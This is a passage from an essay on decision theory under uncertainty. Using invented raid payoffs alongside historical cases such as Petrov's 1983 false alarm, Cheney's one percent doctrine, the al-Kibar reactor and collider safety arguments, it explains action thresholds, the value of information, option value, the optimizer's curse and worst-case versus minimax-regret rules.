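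Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, seems to have come closer to recommending a launch. According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him with a call at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the assistant rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The call reporting 2,200 missiles had probably added no independent evidence, since both numbers seem to have come from the same computers. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball's essay, updated after further documents were released, places them on 3 June 1980.

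In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his commander that the system was giving false information. He was right. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. But Petrov later said that he had not been at all certain (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

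Petrov's estimate of 50 percent was probably too high. The month was tense because Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner. But even if the odds of an attack that night were as high as 1 to 1,000, the satellites' report would have raised them to even only if it was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. The system was new, and Petrov thought five missiles an implausible way to start a war. He also relied on the ground radar, which had not confirmed a launch, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds because the radar could detect missiles only well after they had taken off.

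A launch would have been indefensible at a 50 percent probability of attack. But Petrov was deciding what to report, and an accurate report of his belief would have been "about even, from satellites alone". By calling the alarm false, he reported a lower probability than he believed, out of caution. This makes sense only if he thought his superiors might act on too low a probability, and it isn't clear that they would have. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, says they would have waited for the radar. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) argues that Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. A Chatham House analysis suggests a smaller danger, that a report of an attack could have led to a preliminary command preparing the forces to receive a launch order.

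### The one percent doctrine

In 2006 the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had stated a rule in November 2001, after learning that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Under the rule, if there was a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

Taken as a threshold, the rule is to act whenever p exceeds 1 percent, which is correct if B is at least 99 times C. Cheney had a point, because the usual alternative, waiting until a claim is more likely than not, is correct only if B and C are equal, and they seldom are when a true claim could mean the loss of a city.

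However, B counts only the expected loss that the response would prevent, not the value of the whole city. Suppose a nuclear explosion would kill 100,000 people, the scientists' help has a 5 percent chance of leading to one, and the planned response would halve that chance. Then B is 2,500 lives, and a threshold of 1 percent justifies a response that would take up to about 25 lives if the claim were false. Questioning the scientists and pressing their government to watch them would do much less harm than that. An invasion would do far more, so it would need a higher probability. The same threshold therefore can't be right for every response to a threat.

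Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is a worse rule than acting at 1 percent, because it replaces p with 1 and so removes C, which the formula multiplies by 1 − p. Suppose the commander knows that the target is in one of a hundred houses, all equally likely. If he treats each house as a certainty, he raids all of them, gaining 100 once and losing 150 ninety-nine times, for a total of −14,750.

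The doctrine also doesn't account for how many claims reach 1 percent. If an intelligence service receives 500 claims in a year that each have a 1 percent chance of being true, about 5 will be true. Acting on all 500 could still be worthwhile if B were large enough and C stayed the same for each claim. But C rises as the service acts on more claims, because investigators following one claim can't follow another, and an ally who forgives the first mistaken raid may not forgive the tenth, so the threshold should rise too. Analysts would also have to distinguish claims at 1 percent from a probably much larger number at 0.1 percent, which is difficult because estimates become harder to trust as probabilities shrink.

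Finally, the response can itself be a catastrophe. The nuclear warning in the illustration left a 1 percent chance that the attack was real. An officer who treated that chance as a certainty would recommend a launch, and 99 times in 100 the launch would start a war over a false alarm.

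## Acting now or gathering more information

At a p of 70 percent and a threshold of 60 percent, the commander should raid rather than hold back. But he may also be able to watch the house for another month and then decide. To compare waiting with raiding now, he needs to know what he might learn in that month and what he might lose by waiting.

### What certainty would be worth

Suppose someone who is never wrong offers to tell the commander whether the target is in the compound. If the answer is yes, which has a 70 percent chance, he raids and gains 100. If it is no, he holds back and gets 0. His expected gain with this offer is 0.7 × 100 = 70, compared with 25 if he raids now, so the answer is worth 45 to him. This difference is the *value of perfect information*, the expected value of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved minus the expected value of the best choice now. Here it equals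 the expected loss from a mistaken raid, 0.3 × 150, which the answer would let him avoid.

Ronald Howard set out this idea in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson reprint. Engineers already had a mathematical theory of information, but it measured a message only by the probability of what it reported. By that measure, a report of losing all one's money on the stock market and a report of having whale steak for supper carry the same information if the two events are equally probable. Howard wanted a measure that included the consequences. He imagined a clairvoyant, a source that is never wrong, and used the value of the clairvoyant's information as a ceiling on what any real investigation could be worth. If a surveillance operation would cost the commander more than 45, he can reject it without asking how good it is, just as a company could reject an overpriced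 test of an AI system.

In Howard's example, with dollar amounts added here for illustration, a company is bidding for a contract. It knows only that the work will cost between $0 and $1 million and that the lowest competing bid will be between $0 and $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only about $10,000 to that profit, while knowing the lowest competing bid would add about $281,000. The range of possible competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether it wins. Knowing both would add about $302,000, which is more than the two separate values combined, so an analyst who values each piece of information separately can undervalue the pair.

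Real sources make mistakes, so their information is worth less than a clairvoyant's. *Value of Information*, a set of lecture slides for engineers by Gross, describes an investor who can buy a risky stock with an expected return of 580 or put her money in a savings account for 500. A clairvoyant's forecasts would raise her average return to 1,000, 420 more than the stock alone. Forecasts from an economist with an imperfect record would raise it to 822, so they would be worth 242. When he forecasts a rising market, she buys the stock, as she would have done without him. The 242 therefore comes entirely from the forecasts that lead her to choose the savings account.

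Gross notes that the value of information is never negative, since the investor can ignore a forecast. This assumes that the information is free and that nobody reacts to the search for it. A man hiding in a compound may well react if a stranger asks his neighbours about him.

Deception lowers the value of information by an amount that depends on the starting value of p. When p is 70 percent, the chance to look for the 99-to-1 sign from the deception example is worth 44 to the commander without deception. If the deception probability is 0.2, it is still worth 35, because the sign's absence would remain strong evidence that the target is elsewhere. When p is 20 percent, the same deception probability reduces the value of looking from about 19 to zero, because even if the sign appeared, p would rise only to 54 percent and he still wouldn't raid.

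These values are averages on the commander's own scale, not sums of money. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility, the measure Raiffa and Schlaifer used in 1961, from the most a person should pay for the information. For someone who dislikes risk, the two measures can give different rankings of sources that inform different decisions. Attitude to risk can also change which source is better for a single decision. Suppose a person can take one of two gambles or neither. The first has a 40 percent chance of winning $1,000 and the second a 30 percent chance of winning $3,000, and losing either costs as much as winning it pays. Knowing the first gamble's outcome in advance is worth $400 on average, and knowing the second's is worth $900. But a very cautious person would rather know about the first, because it is more likely to offer a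 safe win.

### Findings that would change the choice

Information has value only if some possible finding would change what the decision-maker does. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a man whose chest pain is typical of angina, which means he has about a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98 percent, and a normal one would lower it to 76 percent. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below that, so neither result would change whether they treat him.

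The same test can be useful for another patient. If a man's pain is less typical, the probability starts at about two thirds. An abnormal result raises it to about 90 percent, and a normal one lowers it to about 41 percent. A physician with a treatment threshold of 50 percent would treat him only if the result was abnormal.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. If it is above the upper one, she should treat without testing, because even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding treatment.

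Suppose the commander can send in an informant who will report tomorrow whether the target is there, with a hit rate h of 0.8 and a false-report rate f of 0.2. Raiding only after a favourable report is worth phB − (1 − p)fC on average. This is positive when p is above the lower threshold, for which Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives the equivalent medical formula:

lower threshold = fC / (fC + hB) = 30 / (30 + 80) = 27 percent

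The upper threshold is the point at which he would raid even after an unfavourable report:

upper threshold = (1 − f)C / [(1 − f)C + (1 − h)B] = 120 / (120 + 20) = 86 percent

When p is 70 percent, the report is worth 22. It is worth most, 36, when p is at the action threshold of 60 percent and the commander is least sure what to do. Its value falls to zero at 27 and 86 percent. If sending the informant in results in a loss equivalent to 10, the commander should do so only when p is between 36 and 79 percent.

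### Three forecasts that start at 70 percent

An analyst can describe an estimate's responsiveness, or how far it is likely to move, by listing the estimates she might hold in a month and how likely each one is. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote three such forecasts that President Obama might have received in April 2011, each starting from a 70 percent chance that bin Laden was in the compound. They couldn't say how the forecasts should have affected Obama's decision because they didn't know his preferences, but the invented raid payoffs show how much the forecasts can differ.

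| Forecast | What analysts may believe in a month | Value of waiting, then choosing | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 25 | 0 |
| Small shifts | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Possible proof | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Certainty | 0% (30% chance) or 100% (70% chance) | 70 | 45 |

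If analysts expect small shifts, the most likely finding raises p to 80 percent and adds nothing, because the commander was going to raid anyway. The gain comes from findings that lead him to call off the raid. If p falls to 50 percent, he avoids a raid that would lose 25 on average, and if the target turns out not to be there, he avoids losing 150. Weighting these by their chances gives a gain of 0.20 × 25 + 0.05 × 150 = 12.5. If analysts expect possible proof, the whole gain of 22.5 comes from the 15 percent chance of learning that the house is the wrong one, because proof that it is the right one wouldn't change his order to raid.

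When there is little to learn, waiting adds nothing because even the lowest estimate, 60 percent, equals the commander's threshold rather than falling below it. If C were 200 instead of 150, his threshold would be 67 percent and the same month of study would be worth about 6.7. To judge whether more study is worthwhile, an analyst therefore needs to know roughly where the commander's threshold lies as well as what her evidence shows.

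The possible estimates in each row average 70 percent, as they must. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a share price. If investors expect a price to rise, they buy now, and the price rises until they no longer expect it to. Similarly, an analyst who says "70 percent, but I expect 80 by the end of the month" should already be saying 80. She can expect to become more certain, but she can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. If Obama's advisers expected Michael Leiter's outside review of the Abbottabad evidence to produce a higher estimate, they should have raised their own beforehand.

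### The cost of delay

The household might leave during the month. If the watchers noticed, the commander wouldn't raid an empty house, but he would lose his chance at the target. If the month could bring only small shifts in probability, waiting is worth 37.5 if the household stays and 0 if it leaves. Raiding now is worth 25, which is two thirds of 37.5, so waiting is better only if the chance of departure is below one third. If the month could bring proof, the limit is about 47 percent.

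Both limits assume that the occupant is equally likely to leave whether or not he is the target. If only the target would leave, departures during the delay prevent some successful raids but no mistaken ones, so the commander can accept less risk. He can accept even less if the occupant might leave unnoticed and raiding an empty house would be as bad as raiding the wrong one.

| What may happen during the month | Highest acceptable chance with small shifts | Highest acceptable chance with possible proof |
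|---|---|---|
| Any occupant may leave, and the watchers would notice | 33% | 47% |
| Only the target would leave, and the watchers would notice | 21% | 32% |
| Any occupant may leave unnoticed | 8% | 13% |

A commander who says he can wait because the target probably won't move is leaving out how reliable his watchers are. A 15 percent chance that the target leaves is easily acceptable if they are reliable, but too high if they aren't.

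Delay can lead to harm even if nobody leaves. Suppose the target would do 20 points of harm during the month. Since there is a 70 percent chance that he is there, waiting would lead to 14 points of harm on average. Waiting is still worthwhile if the month might bring proof, but not if it would bring only small shifts in the probability.

Friedman and Zeckhauser keep the chance of departure separate from responsiveness because a departure changes the situation rather than the analysts' knowledge of it. This helps in practice because the commander may need different people for each estimate. An analyst can judge what another month of photographs will probably show, but an officer who has watched the house may know better whether its occupants are getting nervous.

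### Choices that cannot be undone

Comparing only "act" with "don't act" leaves out the value of waiting, which keeps the choice open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, in work on the development of wild land, that this omission favours irreversible actions. The economist Claude Henry showed the same thing independently that year.

Suppose a government can dam a valley this year, or survey it first and decide next year. The dam would produce benefits worth 10 in its first year and 100 over the rest of its life. A dam built next year would produce only the 100. There is a 20 percent chance that the valley contains a plant found nowhere else, and flooding it would be a loss of 300. The survey would show for certain whether the plant is there. With these invented numbers, the choices are worth:

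- dam now: 10 + 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 50
- never dam: 0
- survey, then decide: 0.8 × 100 = 80

An official who compares only the first two will build now. The government gives up 10 by waiting, but it can then cancel the dam if the survey finds the plant. If it waited but had no survey, it would build and get 100 − 60 = 40. The survey raises this to 80, so the *option value*, which is the value of being able to change a choice after learning something, is 40.

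Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the delay. Suppose the government could build the dam, learn whether the plant had been there, and then drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost. Building now would be worth 10 + 80 = 90, better than waiting. If restoration cost 50, the two plans would be equally good. And if no survey is planned, waiting a year loses 10 and gains nothing. Someone who argues for waiting therefore has to show both that the action is hard to undo and that useful information is coming.

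Waiting can have irreversible consequences too. If the target leaves for good, the commander permanently loses the chance to raid, just as a government permanently loses a valley it floods. A patient with an untreated clot may die before the test result arrives. Option value favours whichever course leaves more useful choices open, even if that course looks less cautious.

Often the decision-maker can commit to part of an action and keep the rest open. The bomber crews did this when they started their engines in June 1980, as did the SEALs when they rehearsed the Abbottabad raid. A partial commitment can make waiting the better choice. Suppose the commander expects small shifts in the estimate, but there is a 40 percent chance that the household will leave during the month. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 37.5 = 22.5, so he should raid now. Now suppose he could station a team nearby, which would subtract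 5 from the value of waiting but cut the chance of losing the household to 10 percent. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 37.5 − 5, or about 29, so he should send the team and wait. But if the team alarmed the household and the chance of losing it were 20 percent instead, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 37.5 − 5 = 25, no better than an immediate raid.

### Learning by acting

Sometimes the decision-maker can't learn more without acting. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* quotes the political scientist Hein Goemans, who says that armies learn things on the battlefield that they can't learn any other way. Two governments may disagree about which would win a war, for instance, and fighting is the most convincing way for either to show the other its real strength.

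An action that looks bad by itself can be worth taking for what it reveals. Suppose an informant names five houses and says that each shelters a wanted man. The commander thinks there is an even chance that the informant is honest and all five men are there. Otherwise he is lying and none of them is. At a p of 50 percent, each raid has an expected value of −25, and raiding all five at once has an expected value of −125. But if the commander raids one house first, he will know whether to raid the others. Half the time he gains 100 five times over, and half the time he loses 150 once and stops:

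0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 150 = +175

He should raid the first house whenever p is above 150 / 650, or about 23 percent, although his threshold for a single raid is 60 percent. This assumes that the other four men stay where they are. If they would all flee on hearing of the first raid, its value falls back to −25.

Acting on a claim tests it only if the result is likely to differ depending on whether the claim is true. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics for suspected pneumonia and the patient recovers within a week. If the alternative is a virus that would have cleared up just as quickly without treatment, recovery is about as likely under either diagnosis. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the doctor learns almost nothing about which diagnosis was correct. She may still have been right to give the drug because it was safe and could have saved the patient's life, but she couldn't justify it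 as a way to test the diagnosis.

### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In 2007 the American government learned that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount the president's decision from the memoirs of Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA. Hayden recalls telling President George W. Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons program. But his analysts found no plant for extracting weapons material from used fuel and no sign of work on a bomb, so he could report a weapons program only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, which would be very hard to show from such an estimate, and he decided not to strike.

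The analysts were more certain about al-Kibar than Obama's advisers later were about Abbottabad. They also had better evidence and agreed more with one another. Yet Bush waited and Obama acted. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain this partly by noting that the United States lost little by continuing to study the reactor, which was years away from producing material for a weapon. Intelligence officers still had useful ways to learn more, and the problem might go away without American action.

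Even a small amount of information can justify waiting if the delay carries little enough risk. Suppose p was 95 percent and an attack had the same payoffs as the raid. Attacking at once would be worth 95 − 7.5 = 87.5, and certainty would raise this to 95. If waiting would bring certainty, it would be better than attacking at once as long as the chance of losing the opportunity was below about 8 percent. A reactor is much easier to keep in view than a man, so the real chance may well have been below that for some time. But the opportunity would have ended before Syria had a bomb, because attacking the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material.

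It is unclear how much this reasoning influenced Bush. According to Hayden, Bush objected that he couldn't justify a pre-emptive attack on such an estimate, and he might have said the same if no further information had been available. But his requirement that a threat be imminent partly reflects the risk of delay, since a government facing a distant threat has time to learn more. Israel evidently weighed the matter differently and destroyed the reactor in an air strike later that year.

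### Collecting too much and stopping too soon

Officials can waste money and time on information that wouldn't affect any decision. In *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA has released, Oldham asked whether the United States would gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of Soviet anti-missile interceptors. He wanted a way to measure the value of such facts because that helps determine which collection systems to buy. If planners would build the same forces whether the Soviet Union had 900 missiles or 1,100, narrowing that range is worth nothing to them, however hard that is to do. Before ordering a study, an official can write down what she would do after each possible result and skip the study if she would do the same thing every time.

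Endless delay is harder to recognise, because each extension may look sensible. Suppose the household has a 10 percent chance of leaving each month, and the commander keeps waiting for one more month of evidence. After ten months, there is a 65 percent chance that the house is empty. Even if he could then be certain who had been living there, a plan to wait ten months would have been worth only about 24 at the outset, slightly less than an immediate raid.

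Each month of surveillance that fails to identify the occupant should also lower the commander's estimate that the next month will succeed. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the surveillance can identify the occupant at all, and that if it can, it has a 50 percent chance of doing so each month. After four months without an answer, the chance that the surveillance works has fallen to about 6 percent. If he still plans as though the next month were as promising as the first, he is ignoring this evidence. He could avoid this by setting a decision date at the start and extending it only if he has reason to expect a particular report.

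The opposite mistake is to stop looking once the findings support the conclusion the analyst wants. This does no harm if she counts everything she has found and assesses it correctly. If she starts out 50 percent confident in a claim and stops as soon as she reaches 80 percent, she will reach 80 at most five times in eight, because her future estimates must average 50. When she does, the claim will be true 80 percent of the time.

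Further reviews can mislead a decision-maker when people leave out the unwelcome findings. Suppose that an official who wants the raid commissions up to five independent reviews and shows the commander only the first one that supports the claim. Each review has an 80 percent chance of supporting the claim if it is true, and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The commander gives the review he sees a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises his estimate from 50 to 80 percent. But at least one of five reviews is almost certain to support the claim if it is true, and has a 67 percent chance of doing so if it is false. The ratio is therefore only about 1.5, and his estimate should be about 60 percent. He can calculate this only if he knows how many reviews the official was prepared to order.

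## Extreme stakes and doubtful probabilities

An official who hides unfavourable reviews misleads the commander on purpose, but an analysis can also be wrong because of an honest mistake. At a threshold of 60 percent, a small chance of such a mistake makes little difference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the analyst's argument about the compound is worthless, which would return p to the 20 percent she started with. Her 70 percent becomes 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 percent, and the commander should still raid. But when a decision needs a probability extremely close to 0 or 1, that decision may depend almost entirely on whether the argument is sound.

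### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", with a vertical bar meaning "given that":

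P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their illustration, the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would barely change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

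Such arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals still get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill.

Flaws can lie in the model or the theory as well as in the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model of the bomb left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Rechecking his arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate, because the fault was in his theory. Nobody yet knew that radioactive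 decay heats the planet.

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, finding a flaw in it is a reason to raise the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. For the same reason, a flaw is grounds for lowering a claim of near certainty, such as a 99.9999 percent probability that a system is safe. When the estimate is middling, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported.

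More arguments help if they can fail independently. Two independent arguments that each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed will both be flawed only one time in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are flawed is about a hundred times as high. The analyst therefore has to find out what the arguments have in common before multiplying their probabilities.

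### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without having destroyed the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year.

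That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. If the chance of disaster given such an error were one in a thousand, the risk would be three in a million, or 1,500 times the published limit.

The argument from cosmic rays had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, everyone alive to consider the question would see an intact Earth, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using the rate at which planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

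Ord and colleagues rightly treat this episode as evidence that experts miss serious flaws, but the repaired argument put the limit lower than the influential analysis had. Many flaws in a safety argument do not overturn its conclusion, and an estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed should account for this.

For the larger collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, the worry was black holes. A safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed:

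- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous on Earth, and yet harmless when cosmic rays make them, only if they shed their electric charge quickly. Current physics suggests they wouldn't.
- If they did both, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can see.

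*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later said in a talk that the chance of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That can only be the probability assuming the physics is right, because nobody can justify that much confidence in an argument, however good.

Ord and colleagues calculated what risk would be acceptable if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. They concluded that CERN needed more than a physicists' report to justify starting the machine, but they did not conclude that CERN should abandon it.

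The 0.15 percent figure is the weak point. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows the right value. A physicist might put it far lower because, even without the three arguments, there is no particular reason to expect a collision to destroy a planet. The formula doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the decision depends on this number.

A fair objection is that this reasoning might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper, concluding that even a reader who is 90 percent sure the paper is wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

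### The optimizer's curse

An analysis can contain no identifiable mistake and still overstate the value of the option it recommends. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1. The option that looks best is probably one the analyst overestimated. Its estimate will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who chooses it should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. With thirty such options, the average shortfall would be about 2.

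The curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is then chosen for its true value rather than because it was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for how fast this happens after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation. If each option is really worth 1 more than the next, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had published.

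If every estimate is equally noisy, the option that looks best is still the one to choose. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the curse is an inflated estimate rather than a bad decision. But the choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects. The projects' true effects all came from the same distribution, with a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates had a typical error of 50 lives for half the projects and 200 for the other, more speculative half. The evaluator picked a speculative project 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative half would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

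Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before making it. The weight on the new estimate is:

weight = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²]

This gives 0.8 for the well-studied projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones. If the evaluator expects a typical project to save nobody, an estimate of 250 lives falls to 200 for a well-studied project and 50 for a speculative one. In titotal's simulation, the correction removed the bias and led to better choices. Outside a simulation, nobody sees the true values, so the evaluator has to guess both spreads, and a bad guess adds a new error.

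The analyst who used Bayes' theorem to estimate p has already made this correction, provided her starting estimate was reasonable, but a commander who compares several plans usually hasn't. If his staff score ten plans and the highest score is +25, he should expect that plan to do worse than its score, especially if it is the one they know least about.

### Choosing when no single probability is trusted

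So far the commander has had one value of p. Suppose his advisers disagree almost as widely as Obama's did over Abbottabad, so that p could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95, and he doesn't trust any single number in that range. The raid is worth −50 at one end and +87.5 at the other. Three rules for choosing give these results:

| Rule | Raid | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: compare each option's lowest expected value | −50 | 0 | Hold back |
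| Minimax regret: compare each option's largest regret | 50 | 87.5 | Raid |
| Expected value at the advisers' average, 0.69 | +22 | 0 | Raid |

Regret here is how far an option falls short of the best one at a given p. Raiding falls 50 short of holding back if p is 0.40, while holding back falls 87.5 short of raiding if p is 0.95.

Under the **worst-case rule**, a person considers a set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this rule reasonable when a probability doesn't exist or the decision-maker doesn't know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave it a firmer basis. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mixture of red and black balls. A bet on either colour might be a bad one, but someone who tosses a coin to choose her colour has an even chance of winning,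 whatever the mixture. She might sensibly prefer the coin toss to either bet, although ordinary expected value gives her no reason to if she likes the two bets equally. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who accepts this kind of hedging, along with some less controversial conditions, must choose as though she had a set of probabilities and followed the worst-case rule.

The theorem doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set. If the commander ignores every estimate below 60 percent, the raid's worst case is 0 instead of −50. In practice, the decision under this rule depends on the most pessimistic adviser he is willing to take seriously.

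Leonard Savage called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it can make evidence useless. Manski gives a medical example in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. A health official knows the cure rate of an old treatment and will run a trial of a new one, which might be better or worse. Before the trial, she decides which results would lead her to switch. If the new treatment is worse, any plan that ever switches could do so after a lucky trial, leaving patients worse off on average. Only a plan that never switches avoids this risk, so the rule keeps the old treatment even if every patient in the trial recovers. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a similar result for cases in which even unlimited data might not show which treatment is better.

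This objection is strongest when the range of possibilities has no limit at the bad end. The commander's range stops at 0.40. If an informant with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-report rate of 0.2 says that the target is there, even the most pessimistic adviser's p rises to 0.73, and the commander should raid under the worst-case rule.

Savage proposed **minimax regret** as a less pessimistic alternative, and Manski prefers it because it counts missed gains as well as losses. In his medical example, it comes close to choosing whichever treatment has the better record. With only two options, the rule means acting on the midpoint of the range of estimates, which for the commander is 67.5 percent. If one more adviser said 20 percent, the midpoint would fall to 57.5 and the decision would reverse, no matter how many others had said 80.

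Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the rule favors. Suppose the commander could instead raid a second house. If the target isn't in the compound, he is in that house with his deputy, and raiding it is worth +200. Otherwise it is worth −150. When p is 0.40, raiding the second house is worth +60, so the regret from raiding the compound rises to 110. The largest regret from holding back is still 87.5, and for the second house it is 220. The rule now favors holding back, though the only change is the addition of an option it ranks last. A defender of the rule can answer that a missed opportunity is a real loss, but it is odd for the commander to call off the raid on the compound because of a second house he doesn't intend to raid.

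**Expected value.** Averaging the advisers' estimates avoids this problem. Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though she had a single probability and maximised expected value. Critics reply that the conditions are less compelling than they look, since many thoughtful people break them when betting on draws from urns. The average also obscures how arbitrary its weights may be. The commander's average of 69 percent is only nine points above his threshold, and a different choice of advisers could put it below.

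The economists John Kay and Mervyn King object to assigning the probabilities at all. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, they argue that when Obama put the odds that bin Laden was in the house at fifty-fifty, he meant that he had to decide without knowing, not that the probability was 0.5. They cite his later complaint that his advisers had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Nobody could have checked whether 80 percent was the right figure for a single house, and giving a number can make a guess seem better supported than it is.

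Kay and King are probably right about what Obama meant. But a president who refuses to state a probability still acts on one, and refusing wouldn't have helped him judge whether it was high enough for him to act.

Sometimes the commander can avoid the dispute by improving the plan, which may be easier than getting the advisers to agree. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates choices that are better under every probability in the set from those that need a further rule, such as judging by the worst case. If a different plan cut the loss from a mistaken raid from 150 to 60, the threshold would fall to 37.5 percent, below the lowest estimate. Raiding would then be the better choice under all three rules.

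### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in public policy is related to the worst-case rule. The version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version follows from the action threshold. If damage would be large and prevention cheap, a government should act even at a low probability, as the engineer did with the leaking dam.

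A stronger version forbids any activity until someone proves it safe. It is most appealing when harm would be permanent and study results are due soon, because waiting keeps the choice open until more is known. But in an epidemic, a new vaccine might have unknown long-term effects, and withholding it might let thousands die. Neither course is provably safe, so the strong version forbids both. Its supporters usually avoid this problem by treating inaction as the safe choice, but they need to defend that assumption. Cheney's one percent doctrine used the same logic to argue for action, because the catastrophe he feared would come from doing nothing.

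*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the moderate idea that a warning of a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after NASA dismissed the warnings of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. The engineers had only their professional judgment to cite, not large statistical trials, and the essay argues that decision-makers often have nothing better. It then considers whether the principle would prohibit almost anything, as long as someone claimed it could cause a big enough disaster. The essay answers that this doesn't matter for artificial intelligence, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That may be true, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

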